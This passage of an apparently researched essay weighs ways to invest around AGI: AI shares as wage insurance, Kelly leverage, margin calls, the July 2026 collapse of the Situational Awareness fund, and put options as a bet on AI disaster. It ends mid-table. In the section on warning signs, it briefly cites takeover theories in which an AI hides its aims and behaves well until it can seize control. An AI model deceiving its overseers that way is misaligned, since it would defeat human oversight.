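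The high prices depend on households being unable to buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. If households could buy these, they could insure themselves fully and most of the premium would disappear. Government payments could have a similar effect. In a more extreme version of the model, output grows tenfold but the household's spending halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners, paid out to households, raises the household's spending to 3.5 times its original level, even if much of the money is wasted. With payments that large, few people would need AI shares as insurance.

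Chen also argues that people who can't insure themselves might rationally want to stop AI, even if it would probably make them richer. In the paper's preface, Chen concedes that this result is incorrect as written but says it holds if the risk of extinction is left out.

The paper's evidence for the premium is that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, though it acknowledges that part of the difference reflects faster growth in earnings. The premium requires that the people who set share prices fear for their own incomes. But very rich households own much of the stock market, and losing a salary would matter less to most of them. Hedging could be raising the price of AI shares, but nobody has measured by how much.

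### What believers proposed to buy

In 2023, LessWrong hosted *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, a discussion in which Oliver Habryka asked Will Eden, Zvi Mowshowitz and Noah Kreutter, who all had experience in finance, how to build a portfolio that would do well as AGI approached.

Eden favored owning a broad index fund. He thought it was extremely hard to know which companies would capture the value, and an index fund automatically holds more of whichever ones succeed. Kreutter preferred to add individual companies, and suggested starting with the chip companies TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, along with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Mowshowitz owned Microsoft and Google but avoided TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, because of the geopolitical risk.

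Kreutter also owned long-dated call options, which pay out if a share or index rises above an agreed price before a set date. Buyers can't lose more than they paid, and a small stake can bring a very large gain, which tempts people who can't afford enough shares. But if the options expire in 2028 and AGI ends the buyer's wages in 2030, they provide no insurance. A commenter in the same discussion cited evidence from 2013 that long-dated options requiring a large rise to pay out lose money on average, perhaps because some buyers enjoy gambling.

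Habryka ended with a plan to put about half of his portfolio in broad index funds and 20% in a technology or AI fund. Another 3 to 5% would go into each of Kreutter's six companies, and 2 to 5% into options.

The shares did well at first. Another commenter calculated that Kreutter's six companies, weighted by size, would have returned 60% a year. An AI index fund mentioned in the discussion returned only 12% in 2024, and its largest holdings had included MicroStrategy, whose share price depends heavily on cryptocurrency. A former hedge fund employee replied that the six companies' return was good even after allowing for risk, but less impressive than 60% suggests, because investors can raise their returns just by taking more risk. The participants' idea of betting against long-term government bonds did less well.

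People who bought AI shares recently have done worse. Nvidia's shares fell 26% in the first 28 days of November 2026, although its latest quarterly revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026).

The early gains are evidence that the participants were right to expect AI companies to prosper. But the gains came while most people still had their jobs, so we can't infer that the shares would be good insurance.

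### Choosing between AI assets

Broad funds are the most likely to include the winning companies, but they provide weak insurance. In Chen's model, dividends across the whole market rise by only half. If share prices rose in proportion, the worker earning $80,000 would need about $1.65 million in an index fund to be fully insured, compared with about $374,000 in AI shares.

Choosing narrower investments requires a theory of where the profits will go. Chip makers gain if AI companies keep buying more computing power, and raw materials gain if mines can't keep up with construction, which Eden thought likely in the early stages. A commenter on *We need a standard set of community advice*, another LessWrong post, doubted that anyone knows enough about the path to AGI for such advice to help.

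Small investors can now buy shares in an AI lab directly. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Index funds, including those in 401(k) plans, will also come to own Anthropic shares over time, according to Revell's *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026).

The shares may still have been too expensive to be good insurance. Investors who got them at the offer price paid $83, but trading opened on 19 November at $111.50. The price had fallen to $88.30 by the end of the next day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so people who bought at the open had lost 21%.

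The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. For a worker with $92,000 to get full cover from its shares, the company would have to be worth more than $15 trillion. That is about three times the current value of Apple, the world's most valuable company.

### How the insurance can fail

AI could take people's jobs without making much money for shareholders. When an AI replaces the $80,000 accountant from the earlier example for $8,000, the employer saves $72,000, but if accounting firms compete on price, most of that goes to their customers. The AI company receives $8,000 and must pay for chips and electricity from that. If a rival offers the same service for $2,000 and the AI company matches the price, its revenue from this work falls by three-quarters, while the accountant is no better off.

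Companies can also grow quickly without making a profit. Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold in 2025, but it lost $42 billion that year, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). The largest profits might go to a company that is still private, or that nobody has founded yet.

Governments might tax AI companies' profits heavily. This would hurt workers less if their government used the money to pay them an income, since they would need less insurance. But a worker in Kenya who owned American AI shares could lose their wages and most of their investment gains, and get nothing from the American government.

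A crash before AGI could leave people without insurance when they need it. On 4 December 2026, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 8% after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. The same day, official figures showed that the US had lost a net 6,000 jobs in November, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). In a severe downturn, a worker with $50,000 in AI shares might lose their job just after the shares had fallen by 60%. If they had to sell them all for $20,000 to pay rent, they would own none when AGI arrived a few years later. Keeping enough cash for a spell of unemployment makes this less likely, but leaves even less money for AI shares.

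### Why AI company staff may need the opposite

People who work for AI companies often own far more AI shares than they need as insurance. At the IPO price, Anthropic's 5,300 employees owned shares worth about $44 million each on average, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The amounts vary widely, and at least 400 early employees have $100 million or more.

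AI company employees who hold most of their wealth in their employer's shares are already insured against AGI automating their work, because their shares will probably have risen a great deal if that happens. They are more exposed if their company fails or the AI boom ends, since they could then lose their job and most of their wealth together. Their new savings should usually go into something that would hold its value if AI disappointed, such as government bonds or shares in companies that have little to do with AI.

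Suppose an engineer has $2 million, all of it in their employer's shares. If the shares triple, the engineer has $6 million; if they fall by 70%, the engineer has $600,000. Under log utility, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to the engineer after the fall as after the rise. If the engineer first sells half the shares and puts the money into safe savings, they end up with $4 million or $1.3 million, ignoring tax and interest. An engineer who is fairly sure that the shares will triple might still keep most of them, but that would be speculation rather than hedging.

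A company's apparent strength does little to protect its shareholders from lasting losses. In Greenberg (2026), *Advisors tell AI equity holders*, the wealth manager Cameron Rogers cites a J.P. Morgan study of companies whose shares fell by at least 70% and never recovered. At their peak, over half of them were profitable, and analysts rated them a "strong buy". Rogers advises clients to decide in advance how much of their family's future should depend on one company, then sell in stages according to fixed rules.

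Employees often can't sell when they want to, because companies restrict sales for months after an IPO. Fore reports that Anthropic's staff, other than its founders, could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Shares in the chip maker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, which hurt employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Many companies also forbid staff from using other trades to offset the risk of such a fall, as participants in the 2023 LessWrong discussion noted.

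### Whether it is wrong to own AI shares

Some people who fear AGI think it is wrong to profit from the companies building it. If investors will pay more for a company's shares, the company can raise money for research more cheaply. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Tangermann reports.

The usual reply is that small investors barely affect how much money AI companies have. Someone who buys Nvidia shares on the stock market pays another investor, not Nvidia. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that Microsoft and Google already had so much money that an individual's purchase wouldn't change what they spent on AI. The same participant had ethical concerns about investing in private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Another pointed out that technology companies pay their staff partly in new shares, so a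 higher share price makes hiring cheaper.

The reply is weaker for an IPO, where the company itself receives the money. According to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for ordinary investors, which could amount to about $16 billion.

A $10,000 investment could do serious harm even though it is a tiny part of $81.3 billion. If, purely for illustration, the whole sum raised the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, that would mean 8 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive, or about one for every $10,000 invested. A better defense than the investment's small size is that someone else would otherwise have bought the shares at almost the same price. The investor's real effect might then be a hundredth or a thousandth as large. People who think Anthropic makes AI safer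 would reject the assumption that the money raises the risk.

Investors could avoid only the companies they consider most reckless. *We need a standard set of community advice* warns that people may ignore investment advice if, for safety reasons, it excludes the company most likely to build AGI. An investor who follows such advice also has less insurance if that company earns most of the profits.

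Owning AI shares could also bias people's judgment about AI. Habryka worried about this and had tried to persuade friends at AI companies to get rid of their shares, which would lose value if governments restricted AI. He had also considered a fund that would buy shares from safety researchers so they could call for a halt or expose wrongdoing without ruining themselves.

The conflict is much smaller for someone who owns only enough AI shares to replace their wages. If a law stopped AGI and halved the value of AI shares, the $80,000 worker would lose $206,000 of their $412,000 holding but keep wages worth $824,000. They would have little financial reason to oppose the law, whereas an engineer with $44 million in shares would have a very strong one.

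## Borrowing to buy AI assets

Few people can afford enough AI shares to replace their wages, and some who expect AGI soon want to own even more than that because they think the shares are far too cheap. They can borrow to buy more, but then they need to be right about AI in the end and also need share prices to hold up in the meantime.

### How much leverage a forecast can justify

The Kelly criterion is a formula for the bet size or leverage that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For an asset that people can trade continuously, it is:

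leverage = expected excess return ÷ variance

The excess return, or edge, is the asset's average yearly return minus the interest rate on cash. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how much returns vary from year to year.

Volatility limits leverage because a loss does more damage than an equal gain can repair. If shares rise by 50% and then fall by 50%, an investor without a loan has 75% of their money left. An investor who doubled their exposure before each move would first double their money and then lose all of it. With leverage L, edge m and volatility σ, wealth typically outgrows cash at a yearly rate of:

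L × m − L² × σ² ÷ 2

In *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, Brown (2026) applies Kelly's formula to an imaginary AI portfolio with an edge of 40% a year and volatility of 50%. The best leverage is 0.40 ÷ 0.25, or 1.6, so someone with $100,000 would borrow $60,000. Their wealth would typically grow at 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 a year, or about 17% in half a year.

Brown also writes that betting twice the Kelly amount or more guarantees losing everything eventually, which isn't quite right. At exactly twice Kelly, or 3.2 in this example, long-run growth above cash is zero, so wealth swings wildly but has no trend. It shrinks toward nothing compared with cash only above that level. The warning is still sound in practice, because an investor at twice Kelly will eventually be down 99%, and a lender would close the account long before then.

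An edge of 40% a year is also very large. If it lasted five years, AI shares would on average end up worth 7.4 times as much as cash. Someone who expects them to end up worth three times as much has an edge of about 22% a year. Their best leverage is 0.88, which means borrowing nothing and keeping 12% of their money in cash. At 50% volatility, borrowing makes sense only for people who expect the shares to be worth more than 3.5 times as much as cash after five years.

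Even these limits are right only if the investor knows the true edge. If they believe it is 40% but it is really 20%, their leverage of 1.6 is twice the Kelly amount and gains them nothing over cash in the long run. A loan that costs four percentage points more than cash earns also reduces the edge, which lowers the best leverage in Brown's example from 1.6 to 1.44.

Full Kelly leverage maximizes long-run growth, which suits an investor with log utility, but many people are more cautious than that. It carries a one-in-two chance that the investor will at some point have only half as much as if they had held cash. At half the Kelly leverage, that chance falls to one in eight, and the investor still gets three-quarters of the growth. For someone with a risk aversion (g) of 3, the best leverage is a third of Kelly, which in Brown's example means putting 53% of one's money in AI shares and borrowing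 nothing.

The best argument for borrowing more applies to young workers, who can count their future wages as wealth. Suppose a worker has $50,000 in savings and future wages worth $351,000, even if AGI ends those wages in eight years. They would want AI shares worth 0.88 times their total wealth, which is about $353,000, or seven times their savings. But a broker can't hold future wages as collateral, so a 14% fall in the shares would wipe out the account. The worker might also lose their job in the same slump.

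### How margin calls work

Loans to buy shares usually use the shares as collateral. If their price falls too far, the lender makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral. An investor who can't provide it has to sell shares to repay part of the loan, or the lender sells the shares for them.

Suppose an investor with $100,000 borrows $200,000 and buys $300,000 of AI shares. The lender requires the investor's stake to be at least 20% of the value of the shares. The shares fall by 20% to $240,000, which reduces the investor's stake to $40,000, or about 17%. The investor has no spare cash, so they sell $40,000 of shares to reduce the loan to $160,000. The shares then fall by another 15%. The investor's stake is now $10,000, and they have to sell another $120,000 of shares, which leaves them with $50,000 of shares and a $40,000 loan.

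If the shares then recover and rise to three times their original price, the investor ends up with about $181,000, before interest. Without borrowing, they would have $300,000. If the shares had instead fallen by a third overnight, the investor would have lost everything and gained nothing from the later rise. In either case, they could have been right about AGI, which companies would profit from it, and what the shares would eventually be worth.

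The table shows how quickly the danger grows with leverage. The growth figures use Brown's 40% edge and 50% volatility, and assume the investor keeps adjusting the loan to hold leverage constant. The other columns assume a single fall in price right after purchase.

| Leverage | Typical yearly growth above cash | Fall that triggers a margin call | Fall that wipes out the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
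| 1 (no loan) | 32% | None | 100% |
| 1.6 | 38% | 53% | 63% |
| 2 | 35% | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 3.2 | 0% | 14% | 31% |
| 4 | −33% | 6% | 25% |

Borrowing the best possible amount adds only about six percentage points to typical growth compared with not borrowing. An investor with that much leverage would lose their whole investment in a 63% fall, which a shareholder without a loan could wait out.

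Many households in South Korea took this risk in 2026. Brown reports that margin loans reached a record 38 trillion won, about $26 billion, in June, as small investors borrowed to buy Samsung, SK Hynix and other makers of memory chips. The country's main share index more than doubled in the year to 22 June, then lost about a third of its value by early August. An investor whose shares fell as much as the index would have lost two-thirds of their money with leverage of 2, and all of it with leverage of 3.

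### The rise of Situational Awareness

The best-documented case of borrowing on an AGI forecast is the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, lost his job as a researcher at OpenAI in April 2024. Two months later he published a 165-page essay of the same name, arguing that AI was on course for AGI and then superintelligence, and that few people outside the AI labs had noticed. He expected physical bottlenecks. AI "is an industrial process", he told the Dwarkesh Podcast, and each new model would require bigger computing clusters, new power plants and eventually new chip factories.

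*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the essay became an investment plan. Aschenbrenner had never managed a fund, but his backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster, became director of research. Aschenbrenner put almost all of his own wealth into the fund. He thought it might be possible to make 100 times one's money if investors suddenly accepted that AGI was coming.

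The fund's first public filing, for the end of 2024, listed six US holdings worth $255 million, mostly in power, cooling and chips, according to a history the blogger kiankyars (2026) reconstructed from official records. A year later, the listed holdings were worth $5.5 billion. The largest positions were in the data-center company CoreWeave, the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy and the chip maker Intel. The fund also owned stakes in several bitcoin-mining companies, whose sites and power connections AI companies could use.

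The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. Aschenbrenner reported the 2026 gain to investors on 24 July 2026 and said it seemed like a good time to put in more money.

Brown argues that the fund's 439% gain in half a year was cause for alarm. Even with a 40% edge and the best possible leverage, a fund would gain that much in half a year less than once a century. With leverage of 3.5, the same portfolio would gain that much in about one half-year in 13, but it would lose about 6% in a typical half-year. So unless the fund's edge was far above 40%, the gain was better evidence of heavy borrowing and luck than of skill.

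Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, made a similar point in an email to The Free Press: "You never go full Kelly." The fund probably went well beyond full Kelly if its leverage was between three and four. At 50% volatility, leverage of 3.5 is optimal only with an edge of almost 88% a year.

### The margin calls of July 2026

*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the fund's leverage inconsistently. It cites the Wall Street Journal for leverage of three to four times, but explains this as borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which would be leverage of four to five times.

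In July, investors began to worry that spending on AI infrastructure wasn't producing clear returns, and the fund's main holdings fell 27% to 54%, according to the market-data company SpotGamma. The fund had also bet against software companies, expecting AI to destroy their businesses. The Free Press reports that those shares rose about as much as the AI shares fell, so the fund lost money on both bets.

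The fund's banks demanded more collateral. It sold shares to meet the margin calls, which pushed prices down further and led to more calls. Roytburg reports that rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and were betting that it would have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the result to a bank run. By 29 July he was trying to sell whatever he could, and early the next day the hedge fund Citadel bought most of the public portfolio for at least 10% less than its market value. The sale paid off the lenders, and about $10 billion was left.

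The fund lost 67% in July. A fund with all its money in AI shares at three times leverage would have lost 90% if those shares fell by 30%, even before the discount to Citadel. The fund's overall leverage may therefore have been lower than the reported figure, perhaps because it also held investments in private companies that it had bought without loans.

The dollar loss is also uncertain. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, reports the $30 billion estimate that the fund sent its investors. This is consistent with a 67% loss on the $45 billion that some reports say the fund had at the start of July, but would have left $15 billion instead of $10 billion. Other reports put the fund's size before the crisis at just over $20 billion.

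The shares Situational Awareness had owned rallied once the fund no longer had to sell, as Sosnick described the next day in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (2026). Unlike Situational Awareness, Citadel could wait for the recovery. Its main fund gained 5.9% in July, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*.

Some of the fund's backers also lost heavily. The trading firm Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, partly on its stake in the fund and partly on bets in Asia, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). But it had invested in the fund early enough that it still had an overall gain on its stake.

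### Why the Anthropic stake survived

The fund kept a stake in Anthropic that Brown put at $5 billion. Anthropic was still private in July, and Brown explains that prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds, won't lend against private shares that have no daily price and are hard to transfer. The fund therefore had no loan against the stake, so no bank could demand its sale when other AI shares fell.

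Aschenbrenner had told one investor that he chose a hedge fund because only the world's most liquid markets would let him profit fully from AGI. Liquidity helps an investor sell, but it also allowed banks to lend against the shares, reprice them every day and force a sale within hours, whereas he managed to keep the investment he couldn't easily sell.

It was still not completely safe. Roytburg reports that he tried to sell $3.5 billion of the stake to two venture capital firms to raise cash, but the deal fell through. If Citadel had paid too little to cover the debts, the fund might have had to give up some of its Anthropic shares.

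Anthropic's November IPO may also make banks willing to lend against its shares, because the shares now have a daily market price. If the fund took such a loan, a fall in that price could lead to a margin call.

### Losses, new forecasts and plans to borrow again

Even after its 65% loss in the third quarter, the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. A 439% gain followed by a 65% loss leaves about 1.89 times the original money, so someone who had $5 million in the fund in January had about $9.4 million at the end of September. Someone who put in $5 million at the start of July had $1.75 million left and needed a 186% gain to break even. These figures don't cover October, when AI shares sold off again.

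Aschenbrenner has not become more cautious about AI since the July losses. In a letter dated 24 November, he forecast superintelligence in 2028 and warned that most of today's companies would lose their value before then. The losses are weak evidence against that date, since share prices can fall for many reasons while AI keeps improving. But Lutz notes that the economy hasn't yet changed as Aschenbrenner expects. US growth is on course for about 3% in 2026, and Aschenbrenner has predicted more than 10%.

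Aschenbrenner may not have given up borrowing. In July he told investors that the fund's leverage was gone. On 19 November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* cited a Financial Times report that he was talking to banks and investors about a "Situational Awareness 2.0" that would use loans again. Neither the loans nor a plan to raise more money in 2027 was final then. According to Dina, the fund had stopped borrowing, but Aschenbrenner wrote in the November letter that it might borrow again at lower levels. So the July statement was true at the time but did not rule out later borrowing.

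Aschenbrenner also wrote that the fund was hiring a chief risk officer and would never again risk its existence, "even if we are totally wrong". Whether the borrower would survive being wrong is a better test of a loan than confidence in the forecast. If its shares fell by a third, a fund with leverage of 1.5 would lose half its capital but survive, while one with leverage of 3 would lose all of it.

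### What the fund's filings left out

Many investors tried to follow Aschenbrenner through his fund's 13F filings, the quarterly lists of holdings that large US investment managers send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. These lists can be very misleading about a fund that uses options, loans or private investments.

A 13F lists an option at the market value of the shares it covers, known as the notional value, rather than at the value of the option itself. At the end of March 2025, for example, the fund listed Intel call options at $459.6 million, which was the price of the 20.2 million shares they covered, at $22.71 each. The options themselves would have been worth much less.

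The distortion was greater a year later. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) reported that the fund's disclosed holdings had more than doubled in three months, to $13.68 billion. But $8.46 billion of this was the notional value of put options, which rise in value when shares fall. Without the puts, the total was about $5.2 billion, slightly less than three months earlier.

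Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* called the puts an $8.5 billion bet against AI chips. If the puts cost a tenth of that notional value, the fund stood to lose about $850 million on them. They may have been a hedge rather than a bet against chips, since the fund also owned foreign chip shares, such as SK Hynix, which generally don't appear in a 13F.

The filings also leave out bets against companies, most derivatives, cash and private stakes, so the Anthropic shares didn't appear in them before the IPO. According to kiankyars, the $5.5 billion listed at the end of 2025 was about 60% of the $9.3 billion in gross assets that the firm reported to regulators the following March. 13Fs don't disclose loans either, so nobody could work out from the filings how far prices had to fall before the banks demanded more collateral.

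The lists are also old by the time they appear, because managers have 45 days after each quarter ends to file them. When Citadel bought the portfolio on 30 July, the latest list showed what the fund had owned on 31 March. Anyone who had copied it was four months behind the fund and didn't know which positions were hedges.

### Call options instead of a loan

The call options that Kreutter favored can provide leverage without a margin call. Someone who has paid for an option in full owes nothing, so no lender can force them to sell, however far the share price falls before the option expires.

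Aschenbrenner's fund has used both loans and options for leverage. It owned call options on Intel throughout 2025, and in September 2026, after repaying its loans, it bought options on Bloom Energy, CoreWeave and the chip maker AMD, according to International Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to the Market After Situational Awareness' Rout* (2026).

The protection is expensive. For a $100 share with 50% volatility and interest rates at 4%, the Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price options, gives a price of about $30.60 for the right to buy the share for $100 at any time in the next two years. The share has to rise above $130.60 before the buyer makes a profit. At 80% volatility, which is plausible for some AI companies, the option costs about $45.

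The table compares three ways to invest $10,000. The first investor buys 100 shares, the second borrows another $20,000 at 8% and buys 300, and the third buys options on 327 shares.

| What happens to the $100 share | Shares without a loan | Shares with a $20,000 loan | Two-year call options |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rises steadily to $300 in two years | $30,000 | $66,700 | $65,400 |
| It falls to $60 overnight, then reaches $300 within two years | $30,000 | Nothing, and a debt of up to $2,000 | $65,400 |
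| It stays at $100 for two years | $10,000 | $6,700 | Nothing |
| It stays at $100 for two years, then jumps to $300 a month later | $30,000 | $66,500 | Nothing |
| It falls to $60 and stays there | $6,000 | Nothing, and a debt of up to $2,000 | Nothing |

In the second row, which resembles what Aschenbrenner hoped for after July, the options do far better than the loan. But they don't pay off if the forecast comes true a month late, which could easily happen to someone whose AGI date has already moved by several years. That person can buy new options when the old ones expire, but if the share is still at $100, each renewal costs almost a third of the share price.

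Putting all of one's savings into options is unwise, however strongly one believes in AGI. Even with Brown's 40% edge, there is about a 19% chance that the share will be below $100 in two years and the options will expire worthless. An investor who had put everything into them would then have nothing left to invest, even if the boom began soon afterwards.

People with enough cash may not need leverage. Suppose someone with $100,000 spends $10,000 on these options and keeps the rest in savings. If the share price triples, they end up with $155,400, ignoring interest. If they had instead spent $32,700 on the 327 shares outright, they would have $165,400, and the shares would not expire. The options would have done better only if the share price had ended below about $70.

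## Whether to bet on a market fall

People who expect AI to end in disaster could bet on share prices falling. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked for years why so few of them do. The answer depends more on how they expect a catastrophe to unfold than on how likely they think it is.

### Short selling and put options

Short sellers borrow a share, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less before they have to return it. If they sell at $100 and buy back at $60, they keep $40, minus a fee to the share's owner. If the price rises to $300, they lose $200, and there is no limit to how much they could lose. Brokers demand collateral from short sellers and can make margin calls, as they do with loans.

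A put option is a contract that pays its owner if an asset falls below an agreed price before a set date. Suppose an index fund trades at $100 and someone buys a one-year put with an agreed price of $70. If the fund falls to $50, the put pays $20. If the fund stays above $70, the buyer loses only what the put cost. Traders call a put like this "out of the money" because it would pay nothing at today's price.

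The Black–Scholes formula gives this put a hypothetical price of about $1.06, assuming 30% volatility and 4% interest. The assumed volatility is higher than usual for a broad index because sellers charge extra for protection against crashes.

### Cowen's challenge

Cowen was skeptical about AI doom before he gave his investment advice. In March 2023, he called for "radical agnosticism" in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution, reasoning that nobody had foreseen where fire or the printing press would lead.

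In October 2024, Cowen responded in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* to people who had told him that nobody can short the apocalypse. He said they could profit from signs of trouble before the end by shorting some markets or betting that prices would swing more widely. They could then, he said, send the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering for a few years.

Cowen's advice became more specific in August 2026, when Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* recommended spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money puts and keeping the rest of one's portfolio in investments that gain when markets rise. Cowen argues that most disasters would include a period of great alarm in which people could cash in their puts. If the disaster never comes, they can regard the puts as a mistaken insurance policy.

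Cowen also thinks short positions are better evidence of what people believe than long positions are. Someone who buys shares because of a mistaken theory about AI can still earn the normal return on shares, whereas someone who buys puts will usually lose money if the theory is wrong. He suspects that people who won't buy puts don't expect things to go so badly.

He doesn't advise betting everything on a crash, and is himself reluctant to be short overall. The hedge fund manager Mark Spitznagel has predicted the worst market crash since 1929, but he similarly warned investors that "Cassandras make terrible investors", according to Fortune (2024).

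### If AI lifts the economy first

The writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting the market a terrible idea. Chivers also sees a smaller but serious chance that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

The first half of this is a good objection to short selling, but a weak one to Cowen's puts. Someone with $300,000 in an index fund could cover all of it with puts for $3,180 a year at the hypothetical price above. If the index tripled, they would have about $897,000 instead of $900,000. If it halved, the puts would pay $60,000, leaving them with about $207,000 instead of $150,000. But spending 1.06% of the fund on puts every year for ten years would leave them about 10% poorer if no crash came.

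In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, which he did, and some recommend call options that pay only if the whole market rises rapidly. They believe AI will transform the economy and might then cause extinction. Yglesias argues that the economic prediction matters most to an investor, and that the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. He admits it is a little embarrassing that the worriers' view isn't easier to tell apart from AI optimism.

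The call options are also an exception to Cowen's rule about what long positions reveal. They expire worthless if the market rises at its usual pace, so their owners, like put buyers, lose money if they are wrong about AI.

*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) describes a portfolio model in which fear of extinction isn't a reason to hold fewer shares. An investor divides their money between bonds, AI shares and other shares. The best mix depends on returns and risks but not on how heavily the investor discounts the future, so a higher chance of extinction changes how much they should spend rather than what they should own. It doesn't change the mix under the Kelly formula either, since the formula has no term for how long the investor expects to live. But the model assumes that returns and risks stay the same from year to year. Cowen argues that they won't,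 because markets will fall as disaster approaches.

### Who collects when everyone dies

In his reply to the forum post by Chow and colleagues, Yudkowsky argues that traders who foresee an event act early because they expect to profit later, when everyone else agrees and prices move. A few traders did this before the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that traders who bet on human extinction could not profit after it happened because they would be dead, and that if they were wrong they might be embarrassed and lose their jobs. Even someone who knew for certain that everyone would die in 2030 could profit beforehand only if other investors became alarmed in time.

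This is a good explanation of why share prices could stay steady even if extinction were likely. It doesn't rule out profiting from a panic beforehand, which is what Cowen wants people to bet on.

Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #88* (2024), also objects that people can be right about an event and wrong about how markets will react to it. Nobody he knows predicted both the fall in share prices during the Covid pandemic and their rebound. Some of his acquaintances made eight times their money, but through short-term bets on volatility and against cruise companies. This partly supports Cowen, because puts also gain when volatility rises.

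Mowshowitz objects to calling the puts insurance. People insure their homes because they would need money badly after a fire, but money would do them little or no good in a catastrophe. On this view, the puts are worth buying only if the market has underpriced them by enough to cover taxes, trading costs and the risk of not getting paid. This argument holds for extinction, but not for a slump in which the buyer loses their job and needs money more than usual. Mowshowitz accepts that puts far out of the money, combined with bullish investments, would make sense at a reasonable price.

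He also warns against acting too early. Someone who predicted in 2001 that a housing bubble would burst between 2006 and 2010 shouldn't have shorted housing immediately. One of Cowen's critics recalled hearing Cowen cite 30-year mortgage rates as evidence against catastrophic risk in July 2008. At the time, hardly anyone who worried about AI expected market prices to reflect the risk for years. Index puts bought that month would have paid off within a year, but because of the financial crisis rather than AI.

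### Whether there would be warning signs

One of Cowen's critics on Twitter argued that there would be no period of alarm, because AIs would already control all infrastructure by the time humans started to worry about a takeover. Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) replies that the critic is a human who is already worried. People who say that markets will never fall early are predicting that their own ideas won't spread, and Cowen asks why years of further evidence would convince nobody else if today's evidence was enough to convince the critic.

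But belief in the danger could spread without share prices falling, because investors who feared AI might still hold its shares if profits were soaring. Some theories of AI takeover also predict that the evidence will be reassuring until it's too late, because an AI that planned to seize control would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Similarly, an engineer who has studied a bridge's plans can expect it to collapse without creaking first. Cowen calls the position absurd but concedes that it isn't strictly self-contradictory.

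Some evidence suggests that fear of AI can move markets early. In early 2026, Citrini Research published a fictional report, dated June 2028, in which US unemployment had reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 had fallen 38%. IBM's shares then fell 13% and software and payments companies lost over $200 billion of market value in a day, according to *Everything is (going to be) awesome*. However, the report was about lost jobs and weak spending rather than extinction, and losses on that scale in a few industries wouldn't make a put on the whole index pay out. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) also cautioned that someone can predict a technology correctly and still be wrong about its economic effects.

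### What has to go right for a put to pay

A put option helps its owner only if the market falls far enough before the option expires, the seller can pay, and the owner has time to use the money.

Cowen says investors don't need ten-year options, since they can buy new puts each year. That keeps the agreed price in line with a rising market, but the puts can still miss large falls. If the index rose from $100 to $160 and then halved to $80 within the year, the $70 put would pay nothing. Yearly puts would also pay nothing if the index fell by 20% a year for four years, a total loss of 59%.

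Owners can do better by selling their puts before expiry. If the index fell by 20% in three months and volatility rose to 45%, the $1.06 put would be worth about $6.40, even with the index still well above $70. A temporary market panic could therefore be enough for an owner to profit, provided they sold before it passed.

The seller's solvency is less of a worry in moderate crises. In the United States, a clearing house guarantees exchange-traded options, so the buyer doesn't depend on one seller. In a catastrophe, though, the buyer would be paid only if the clearing house, the broker and the banks all kept working.

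Suppose someone spends $5,000 on these puts. If the index halves, they get about $94,300. If it falls by 38%, as in Citrini's story, they get $37,700. A rule for whether to buy is:

break-even chance = price ÷ (payout × chance of using it × value of a dollar then)

The "chance of using it" is the chance of both getting paid and having time to benefit. The value of a dollar is measured against that of a dollar spent today. The table's inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out interest and smaller market falls.

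| What happens | Chance of using the payout | Value of a dollar then | Break-even chance, per year | The same chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
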